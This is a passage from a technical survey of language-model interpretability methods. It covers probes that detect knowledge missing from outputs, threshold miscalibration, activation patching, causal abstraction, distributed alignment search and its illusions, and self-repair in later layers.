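$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\big]$$

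Two correct answers and three incorrect ones form six pairs, so $K$ is 5/6 if one pair is in the wrong order. A model has hidden knowledge if some score that uses its internal states gives a higher average $K$ than every score that uses only its output probabilities.

The team sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, a linear probe gave a $K$ 40% higher than the best of the three output scores tested (14% higher for Llama and 57% for Gemma). On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

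Part of the gap may again come from training, since the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores used none. A random score would also sometimes rank the correct answer first, especially where the samples contained few distinct wrong answers.

### A good ranking and a bad threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used a task with one-word answers, which let them follow the answer up to the output. The model reads the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid. The others differ from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time.

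A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument structures absent from its training data. Some of this performance came from conclusions that sound implausible on their own, because a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises deleted from the prompt. Plausibility helps less when the invalid conclusion keeps the same words but swaps who did what to whom. For these conclusions, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

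The team then looked at the model's own logit margin of YES over NO, with no probe at all. Its AUROC was 0.887, so most of the information had reached the last step. But the margin was positive on all 1,200 items. Its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, which is where the answer switches to NO. A made-up example with six conclusions shows how such an offset hides a good ranking:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3 |
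|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.0 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.5 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 1.6 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 increases the number of correct answers from three to five out of six, without changing any margin.

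Villuri and colleagues repaired the real model in the same way, by counting an answer as YES only if the margin exceeded a threshold $\tau$. They fitted $\tau$ on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every structure. The fitted value was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labels, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

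Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the mean margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%. The order of the items stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.79), which suggests that the examples mostly corrected the model's tendency to answer YES and taught it little about logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning probably adds computation as well.

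The offset depended heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUROC varied much less. The base version of the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, so the offset did not come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The threshold was no longer the problem in larger models. The 4B model had a well-centred margin with an AUROC of 0.979 and answered 93.2% of the items correctly. The 8B model had an equally good margin but only 84.8% accuracy, largely because 113 of its 1,200 written responses contained neither YES nor NO. Taking the 8B model's answers from its margin instead, with a fitted threshold, raised its accuracy to 94.2%.

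### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues compare the AUROC of the logit margin with that of a probe to distinguish three regimes:

- **Miscalibrated:** the margin ranks the items well, but nearly all margins are on one side of the threshold. One fitted number repairs the answers.
- **Concealed:** the probe ranks the items well, but the margin's AUROC is near 0.5. Recovering the answer requires access to the internal states.
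- **Absent:** the probe and the margin both do poorly, so there is little for a linear probe to recover.

Most of the failure in the logic task was miscalibration. Concealment, measured by the probe's lead over the margin, was 0.076 for the 0.6B model and 0.008 for the 8B model. Probes were still slightly useful in the larger models. One gave the correct verdict on 63% of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong.

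To show a case where the correct answer is absent internally, the team asked the 0.6B model to judge proposed final positions for an ant after a series of moves on a grid. The wrong positions were correct positions from other items, so a position alone could not reveal whether it was correct. The model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. With two or three moves, they were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests that the model had partly worked out the answer and that the readout missed some of it.

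Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That holds for their logic task, but it does not explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Their measure, $K$, depends only on the order of the scores for one question. Adding the same offset to all of those scores does not change their order, so a bad threshold cannot be why the probe did better there.

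Another problem with probes is that when models write free text, a good probe is not enough to establish hidden knowledge, because the visible answer may predict correctness better. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write a conclusion instead of judging one, and had two other language models grade the results. In the 4B model, a classifier with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, while probes on the hidden states reached 0.818. The classifier did so well because these models often failed by writing fragments. It might do worse on the trivia questions of Orgad and colleagues, since a wrong city name looks much like a right one.

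### When the ranking is upside down

Laubrock (2026) argues in *Represented but misread* that a bad threshold cannot explain every gap between probes and answers. The argument uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers.

Suppose someone has to pick out the AI-written texts in a pile. Let $H$ be the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and $F$ the share of human texts that the judge calls AI. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are then

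$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

A judge with $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.5$ has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of −0.5. A judge with $H = 0.5$ and $F = 0.16$ has the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0.5. They are equally good at telling the texts apart, but the second is less likely to say "AI".

If a model gives nearly every text the same answer, $H$ and $F$ contain little information. Laubrock therefore calculates sensitivity from the AUROC of the logit margin, as $d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\mathrm{AUROC})$. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of zero, and the 0.887 from the logic task gives about 1.7.

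Like the AUROC, this sensitivity does not depend on where the threshold is. A value below zero means that human texts tend to have higher margins for "AI" than AI texts do, which the threshold's position cannot explain. In one such case, Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the arbitrary labels "B" and "A". With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, and fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

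The same calculation is useful for refusals to answer. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,369 questions, a probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups. The model abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, which gives a sensitivity of about −0.1. Lowering its threshold for abstaining would therefore not have helped much. The probe's accuracy may overstate how well it detects unanswerable questions, since the answerable questions came from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones did not, and a probe could pick up the difference in style.

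Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts were by a human or an AI. Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant, beginning with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. A second task used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which the models had to judge true or false. The table gives the sensitivity of the answers for some of the models:

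| Judgment | Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of textbook summaries | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Author of newspaper segments | Qwen3 8B | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| Author of chat messages | OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.28 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Truth of negated statements | Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

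Post-training lowered sensitivity to authorship in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across the six model families. The effect depended on the wording of the prompt, and only 8 comparisons showed a decrease with all three prompts that Laubrock tried. For negated statements, post-training fixed the models that had done badly and left Qwen3 at the highest value the test could measure.

Probes did well on both tasks. They distinguished true negated statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, and their median sensitivity to authorship ranged from 1.35 for chat messages to 3.70 for textbook summaries. But classifiers using only word frequencies did as well or better on authorship, so the authorship probes may have detected little more than vocabulary and style.

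It would also be misleading to say that Qwen3 identified the right author internally and reported the opposite. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI in the chat messages, but the AI messages in this collection had fewer long words and nouns than the human ones and were easier to read. A probe trained on newspaper segments made the same kind of mistake and ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A model with one fixed idea of AI style can therefore score above chance on one kind of text and below chance on another without having a correct internal answer for either.

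The negated statements are better evidence of a correct internal verdict that does not reach the answers. However, in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a truth probe trained on statements without "not" had negative sensitivity on the negated ones, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones. It had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

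### What post-training changed

To find out which layers were responsible, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. This works without any adapter because both versions started from the same weights. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, the two judgments gave different results:

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | Sensitivity to author, textbook summaries | Sensitivity to truth, negated statements |
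|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | 4.15 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 | 1.21 |

For authorship, the first eight layers determine whether the model does well. For negated statements, the fine-tuned upper layers are enough for a full repair, and in further tests the repair came mainly from layers 9 to 16. Some stitched models gave results outside the range of the two original models, such as the −0.50 here, so stitching also creates effects of its own.

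Activation patching between the two versions traced the difference in sensitivity to the activations for the question that follows the textbook summary. At layer 16 of Apertus, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations for the question with the base model's raised its sensitivity from −0.04 to 0.41, nearly the base model's 0.43. The reverse swap lowered the base model's sensitivity to −0.42. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's activations for the summary itself had almost no effect. So by mid-depth, the two versions differed in the information that the positions after the summary had taken from it.

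However, fine-tuning also changed the representation of the text. In Apertus, the activations for the summary carried part of the difference up to layer 12. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for a negated statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the repair, so the base model's upper layers could already use the changed representation.

Laubrock also trained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. Sensitivity rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. With random labels, the three values were −0.06, 0.03 and −0.21. A little training was enough to make the model use the signs of AI writing in news, including on texts where those signs indicated the wrong author.

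### A late layer that writes the wrong number

An answer can also change partway through the network. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. But in the 1B model, a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards.

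To see when the wrong number appeared, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding directly to an earlier layer's residual stream. In the 3B model, the top-ranked number was 10 just before the MLP of layer 26 and 14 just after it. When Venkatesh replaced that MLP's output with its average from lists of different words, the model correctly answered 9 for nine apples and 11 for eleven, but wrongly answered 11 for ten and 13 for twelve. Separating the words with commas made the 3B model count ten apples correctly.

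Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count. The results for the 1B model fit this less well, because the leading number before the responsible MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words. In most cases, then, the MLP replaced one wrong number with another. Removing its output never produced the correct answer. The probe is weak evidence too, because it used only 13 prompts, which got longer with every extra apple. It could have predicted the count from prompt length, which the model might never use as a count.

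### Information at the input and at the output

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested a more general version of the idea that the loss comes late. They used five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and three kinds of prompt: instructions before the sentence, instructions after it, and worked examples without instructions. They trained probes for the correct answer at the tokens of both the sentence and the model's response.

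Across the three kinds of prompt, probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points at the input tokens and ±2.2 points at the output tokens. Its rank correlation with the model's own accuracy was 0.62 at the output tokens and −0.15 at the input tokens. This agrees with Laubrock's finding that, at mid-depth, the positions after the text carried the change in the answers.

Some of the correlation at the output may arise, though, because the output tokens include the "yes" or "no" that the model has just written. A probe that detects this word will be right whenever the model is. Consistent with this, the probe's predictions at the output agreed with the model's answers most often in early layers, where a token's identity is easy to recover.

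Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instructions. Blocking it only from the input sentence lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points. Blocking it from everything after the instructions lowered accuracy by 58 points, but the probes at the input lost only 0.8 points. Accuracy had averaged about 66%, so the larger drop leaves it far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. The model must often have stopped giving a valid answer, so the test measures whether the model follows the required format more than whether it can express a judgment.

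### Parts that do not add up to an answer

A probe can also detect the information needed for an answer that the network has not worked out. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) gave vision-language models, which take both images and text, a picture of up to eight cards. Each card lists an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. With eight cards, the model must choose three items that fit the budgets and all other conditions, and only one of the 56 possible choices is valid.

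Gemma-3-27B recovered every fact correctly from individual cards but made a valid choice in only 19.75% of the eight-card problems. Missed details in the crowded picture do not fully explain such failures, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B also failed when it read the details correctly. In 362 of 400 problems, it answered every question about the individual items correctly from the full picture, yet it made a valid choice in only 5.8% of those 362. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right three items 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them, but only 12.25% of the time when it had to work out which ones they were, so finding items was not the main difficulty either.

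Before the model answered, probes could predict to some extent whether an item belonged to the solution, with average AUROCs between 0.685 and 0.729 for eight-card pictures in four models. These predictions were too weak to count as a hidden solution. Even eight probes that were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 43% of the time, and these probes were much weaker. Dai and colleagues also decline to treat the probe results as evidence that the model had solved the problem.

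### Telling the failures apart

The following comparisons help to narrow down what went wrong, provided that the probe has passed the usual controls:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A classifier using only the text matches the probe | No evidence yet of an internal answer |
| Margin has a high AUROC, but nearly all margins are on one side of the threshold | Bad threshold |
| Margin has a high AUROC and is well centred, but written answers are poor | Failure to produce a usable answer |
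| Margin has an AUROC well below 0.5 | Information used the wrong way round |
| Probe has a high AUROC, but the margin is near 0.5 | Readout misses the information, or a late layer overrides it |
| Probes find parts of the answer but not the whole | Unfinished computation |

With more than two possible answers, a single margin is not enough. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the final activation and $S$ the logits of all the candidates. The information lost between the activation and the logits is

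$$I(Z; R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid R)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains after seeing $S$ or $R$. Estimating this loss means training one decoder on the activation and another on the full set of logits, then comparing them on new examples.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a decoder that reads an activation with one that reads the logits in Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which of six words went with a given name. On the 193 test items that the fully trained model got wrong, the activation decoder had no detectable advantage. However, the two decoders were right only 14.0% and 18.1% of the time, about as often as random guessing, so they were too weak to show that the logits had kept all the information in the activation.

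A successful repair doesn't settle the question either. In the same model, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered the activation towards the correct word and fixed 241 of 271 errors. When a probe chose the word, steering fixed 174. Steering towards the correct word supplies the answer, so the 241 repairs show only that the later layers can respond to it. The 174 repairs are more informative because the probe read the target from the model's own activations, but they do not show that the unmodified network uses the same direction.

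The absence of a correct internal answer is the hardest diagnosis to confirm, because a different probe might find the answer where the first one failed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a test of function vectors, which are activation vectors that can make a model perform a task without the usual examples. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output even though the logit lens, a trained version of it and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer.

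## Testing which internal states cause an output

A probe can suggest which of a network's activations represent an answer. To test whether the output depends on those activations, researchers change them and rerun the rest of the network.

Much of this work uses a small task, indirect object identification. The model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of their prompts, and the average difference across all prompts was 3.56.

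### Ablation and patching, step by step

Ablation removes the information in a component's activation, and activation patching swaps it for information from another prompt. The steps are the same:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and record the margin.
2. Choose a component, such as an attention head, and a replacement for its activation. In ablation, the replacement is zeros or an average over other prompts. In patching, it is the activation that the component computes on an altered prompt.
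3. Run the clean prompt again, insert the replacement at that component, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure how much the margin has changed.

Suppose the altered prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is "John". With made-up logits, the results might look like this:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
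| Altered prompt | 12.4 | 15.9 | −3.5 |
| Clean prompt, head A patched | 14.2 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| Clean prompt, head B patched | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

The share of the difference between the prompts that a patch reproduces is

$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

which is 2.8/7 = 40% for head A and zero for head B. The model still answers "Mary" after the patch to head A, so a test that looked only at the answer would have missed the effect.

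The choice of replacement determines what the test can detect. When both prompts call for a name, patching between them cannot show which components make the model produce a name at all. Replacing activations with zeros removes everything, including any constant value that later components rely on, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead used average activations over prompts with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar of the sentence but remove the information about which name is repeated.

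The team also wanted to know which later components each head affects. Their method, path patching, replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the one that leads straight to the logits. Working backwards from the logits, they found a circuit of 26 heads. Its main parts work as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
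2. At the last position, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this signal on, which lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John". The signal depends more on where the first "John" stands in the sentence than on the name itself.
3. Name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

When the team ablated every attention head outside the circuit, 87% of the margin remained.

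### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to test claims about which parts of a network matter and what they compute. Researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and map each variable to some of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

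Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The proposed algorithm sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first two objects are equal and to 0 if not, does the same with $B_2$ for the other two, and answers yes if $B_1 = B_2$. Here is a simplified version of their example network, for inputs that are 0 or 1:

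$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

$$y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$$

The network answers yes when $y = 0$. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero only when the first pair matches, the mapping assigns $B_1$ to these two units together, and $B_2$ to $h_3$ and $h_4$.

An interchange intervention processes a base input but sets one variable to the value it has on a source input. Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and the first pair of the source input is (0, 1). In the algorithm, copying $B_1$ from the source changes it from 1 to 0, which changes the answer from yes to no. In the network, copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source sets them to 0 and 1, so $y = 1$ and the answer is also no.

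Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of $N$ such tests in which the network's output $\hat{y}_n$ after the intervention agrees with the algorithm's output $y_n$:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_n = y_n\big]$$

With this mapping, interventions on $B_1$ have an IIA of 100% over all possible pairs of inputs. If the mapping assigned $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone, the IIA would be 66%. In the example above, copying only $h_1$ changes nothing, because $h_1$ is zero on both inputs.

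### Learning which direction to patch

In trained networks, variables often do not line up with individual units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a direction, or several, along which to patch. For one direction $d$ of length one, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[d \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\, d$$

Everything at right angles to $d$ keeps its value from the base input. Training starts from a random direction, applies the patch to many pairs of inputs, and adjusts $d$ to minimize

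$$-\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid \text{base}_n, h'_n)$$

where $y_n$ is again the answer that the algorithm gives after the same intervention. The network's own weights stay fixed. As Geiger and colleagues recount, researchers could not match individual units to variables in a network trained on the two-pairs task, but they succeeded after rotating the activation space.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used DAS to find the position signal in GPT-2 small. Their source prompts swap the names in the first clause, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is still "Mary", but the position signal is reversed, so copying only this signal should make the model answer "John".

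Patching along one learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 lowered the margin by 141% on average (100% would bring it to zero) and changed the answer on 75% of the prompts. Patching the entire residual stream vector at the same position lowered the margin by 124% and changed 55% of the answers. As a check, the team computed the direction that most strongly shifts the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other, without fitting it to the model's output. Patching along this direction lowered the margin by 112%, which is good evidence that the residual stream carries the position signal at that point.

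### Activations the model never produces

Oddly, one direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. The usual interpretation is that DAS has separated the signal from other information that interferes with it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the training objective can produce the same result by pushing the activation to a value that neither input would produce.

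Suppose the activation has two coordinates and the margin is their sum. The source activation differs from the base activation by (1, 0), so patching all of it raises the margin by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the margin by 1.207. The extra effect comes from changing the second coordinate, which has the same value on both inputs. The remainder of the difference, (0.146, −0.354), would lower the margin by 0.207. To first order, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has a negative effect.

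Let $\theta$ be the angle between the change in the activation and the direction along which the margin rises fastest. If these are the same for every pair of inputs, the largest effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The maximum effect is 1.2 times that of the full patch at 45 degrees and 3.4 times at 80 degrees. The standard DAS objective rewards larger effects, so training tends to find directions near this maximum. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to target the full patch's effect, most of the excess disappeared. The result held across fourteen models, so a larger effect alone is not evidence of a cleaner signal.

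Patching whole vectors at only some token positions can also create unusual combinations of activations. In Pythia-410m, copying the activations at two words from one movie review into another had about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire review.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, started copying the right name. The researchers suspected that this backup behaviour came from training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

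*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The paper compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the layer's direct contribution to the logits, with all other contributions held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logits when the layer is ablated and the later layers recompute. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and after its ablation the later layers together add 1.4 more than before. The direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is 0.6.

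Researchers ablated each layer on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated a middle layer, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the leading answer's logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower that logit and now lowered it less. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant in the intact network, unless researchers also check how the later layers responded.

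Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. This similarity is 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for exact opposites. In five of the seven model families they tested, the average was about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's vector, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added a vector partly in the direction of the missing one, especially early in the network.

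Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces several features and the next one removes those that do not fit the context, but did not test this. The pattern cannot account for all self-repair, because GPT-2 small has backup name movers even though GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern.

### Dormant paths and edited facts

Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can have exactly the expected effect without changing the activation that normally carries the information. They give the example of a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output:

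$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the information travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is zero on every input.

Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch from a run on $x = 3$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The patch adds half the difference in $h_1$ to each of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output is $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$, as if the input had been 3, although $h_3$ has not changed.

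Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a DAS direction in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but seems to contribute little to the task. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768, so it ignores at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden space. The team split the learned direction into the part that this matrix reads and the part that it ignores:

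| Patch in the MLP | Average fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| All hidden values | −8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% |
| Part of the direction that the output matrix reads | 13.5% |
| Part of the direction that the output matrix ignores | 0% |

Dropping the part of this direction that cannot reach the output removed most of the patch's effect. That should not happen if the MLP normally passes on the position signal along it. Patching all the hidden values slightly raised the margin, so the learned direction's large effect also differs greatly from what the MLP contributes when it processes the other prompt.

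Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-value network partly supports the first objection. As Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating its hidden space can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input, so which direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of coordinates. In the language model, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the distinction is less arbitrary there. The gap between 46.7% and −8% also needs an explanation, whether or not it counts as evidence of an illusion.

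Dormant paths may also explain a puzzling result about editing facts. Researchers often look for the layer that stores a fact, then change its weights to see whether the model's answer changes. A common edit adds a simple matrix to the weights:

$$W' = W + a b^\top$$

Suppose an edit changes a layer's weights from $W$ to $W' = W + ab^\top$. If $k$ is the activation for "Eiffel Tower" and $b \cdot k = 1$, then $W'k = Wk + a$, so the edit adds the vector $a$ to the layer's output for "Eiffel Tower". It leaves the output unchanged for any activation at right angles to $b$. With a suitable $a$, the edited model might output "Rome" as the tower's location. This calculation holds whether or not the original weights stored the tower's location.

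*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that editing a layer's weights can change a model's answer about a fact even when the fact does not seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can also work through a dormant path. A successful edit shows that changing these weights can change the answer, but it doesn't show whether editing another layer would have worked as well or better.

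### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour almost perfectly may still be only part of the explanation. For example, a network might have two separate circuits, each able to produce the right answer on its own. Ablating everything outside the first leaves the network's answer correct, so the first circuit looks like the whole explanation. The same test on the second circuit gives the same result.

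Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether their circuit was complete. Let $F$ be the average margin, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. For a set of components $K$ within the circuit, they removed $K$ from both and compared the results:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

In the example with two circuits, removing the first leaves $C$ with nothing, while $M$ works normally because it still has the second. This large difference shows that $C$ is incomplete.

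The team compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. The simpler circuit came within about 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the larger one was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit would therefore have been the better explanation if reproducing the behaviour were the only test. But it did worse on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same function.

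The larger circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one, in which the team searched for the most damaging sets of heads and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit does not include.

### Any network, any algorithm

Different algorithms can also fit the same network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved an extreme version of this. DAS rotates the activation space before it replaces some of the coordinates, but causal abstraction as such allows any invertible mapping $\phi$. An interchange intervention then maps both activations with $\phi$, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and maps the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. If $\phi$ can be as complex as necessary, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five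 conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that each input produces a different activation, so $\phi$ can compute any of the algorithm's variables from the activation. The third means that some activation always leads to the output the algorithm requires after an intervention, and $\phi^{-1}$ can produce that activation. The mapping can therefore be, in effect, a huge lookup table that computes the algorithm itself.

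Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that could not solve the task, using invertible neural networks as mappings. On the two-pairs task, they reached an IIA above 80% in a small network with random weights. They then tested a simple algorithm for indirect object identification on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. When the models had random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size.

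In the largest of these models, an eight-layer mapping had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000. The IIA of a linear mapping rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed that powerful probes have the same problem.

The complex mappings also had a weakness. When the test prompts contained names that were absent from the training prompts, the IIA was low.

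### Which mappings to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is useless without a fixed limit on the mapping. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, because the mapping shows how to control the network's output. But they think a good explanation should also help predict what the network does on untried inputs.

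If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgments, the same method should work with arrows pointing up and down. A mapping fitted to shapes and faces that amounts to a lookup table gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore want mappings that fit how the network itself processes information, and want them tested on inputs not used to fit them. They cite work in which causal variables found with linear mappings helped to predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task.

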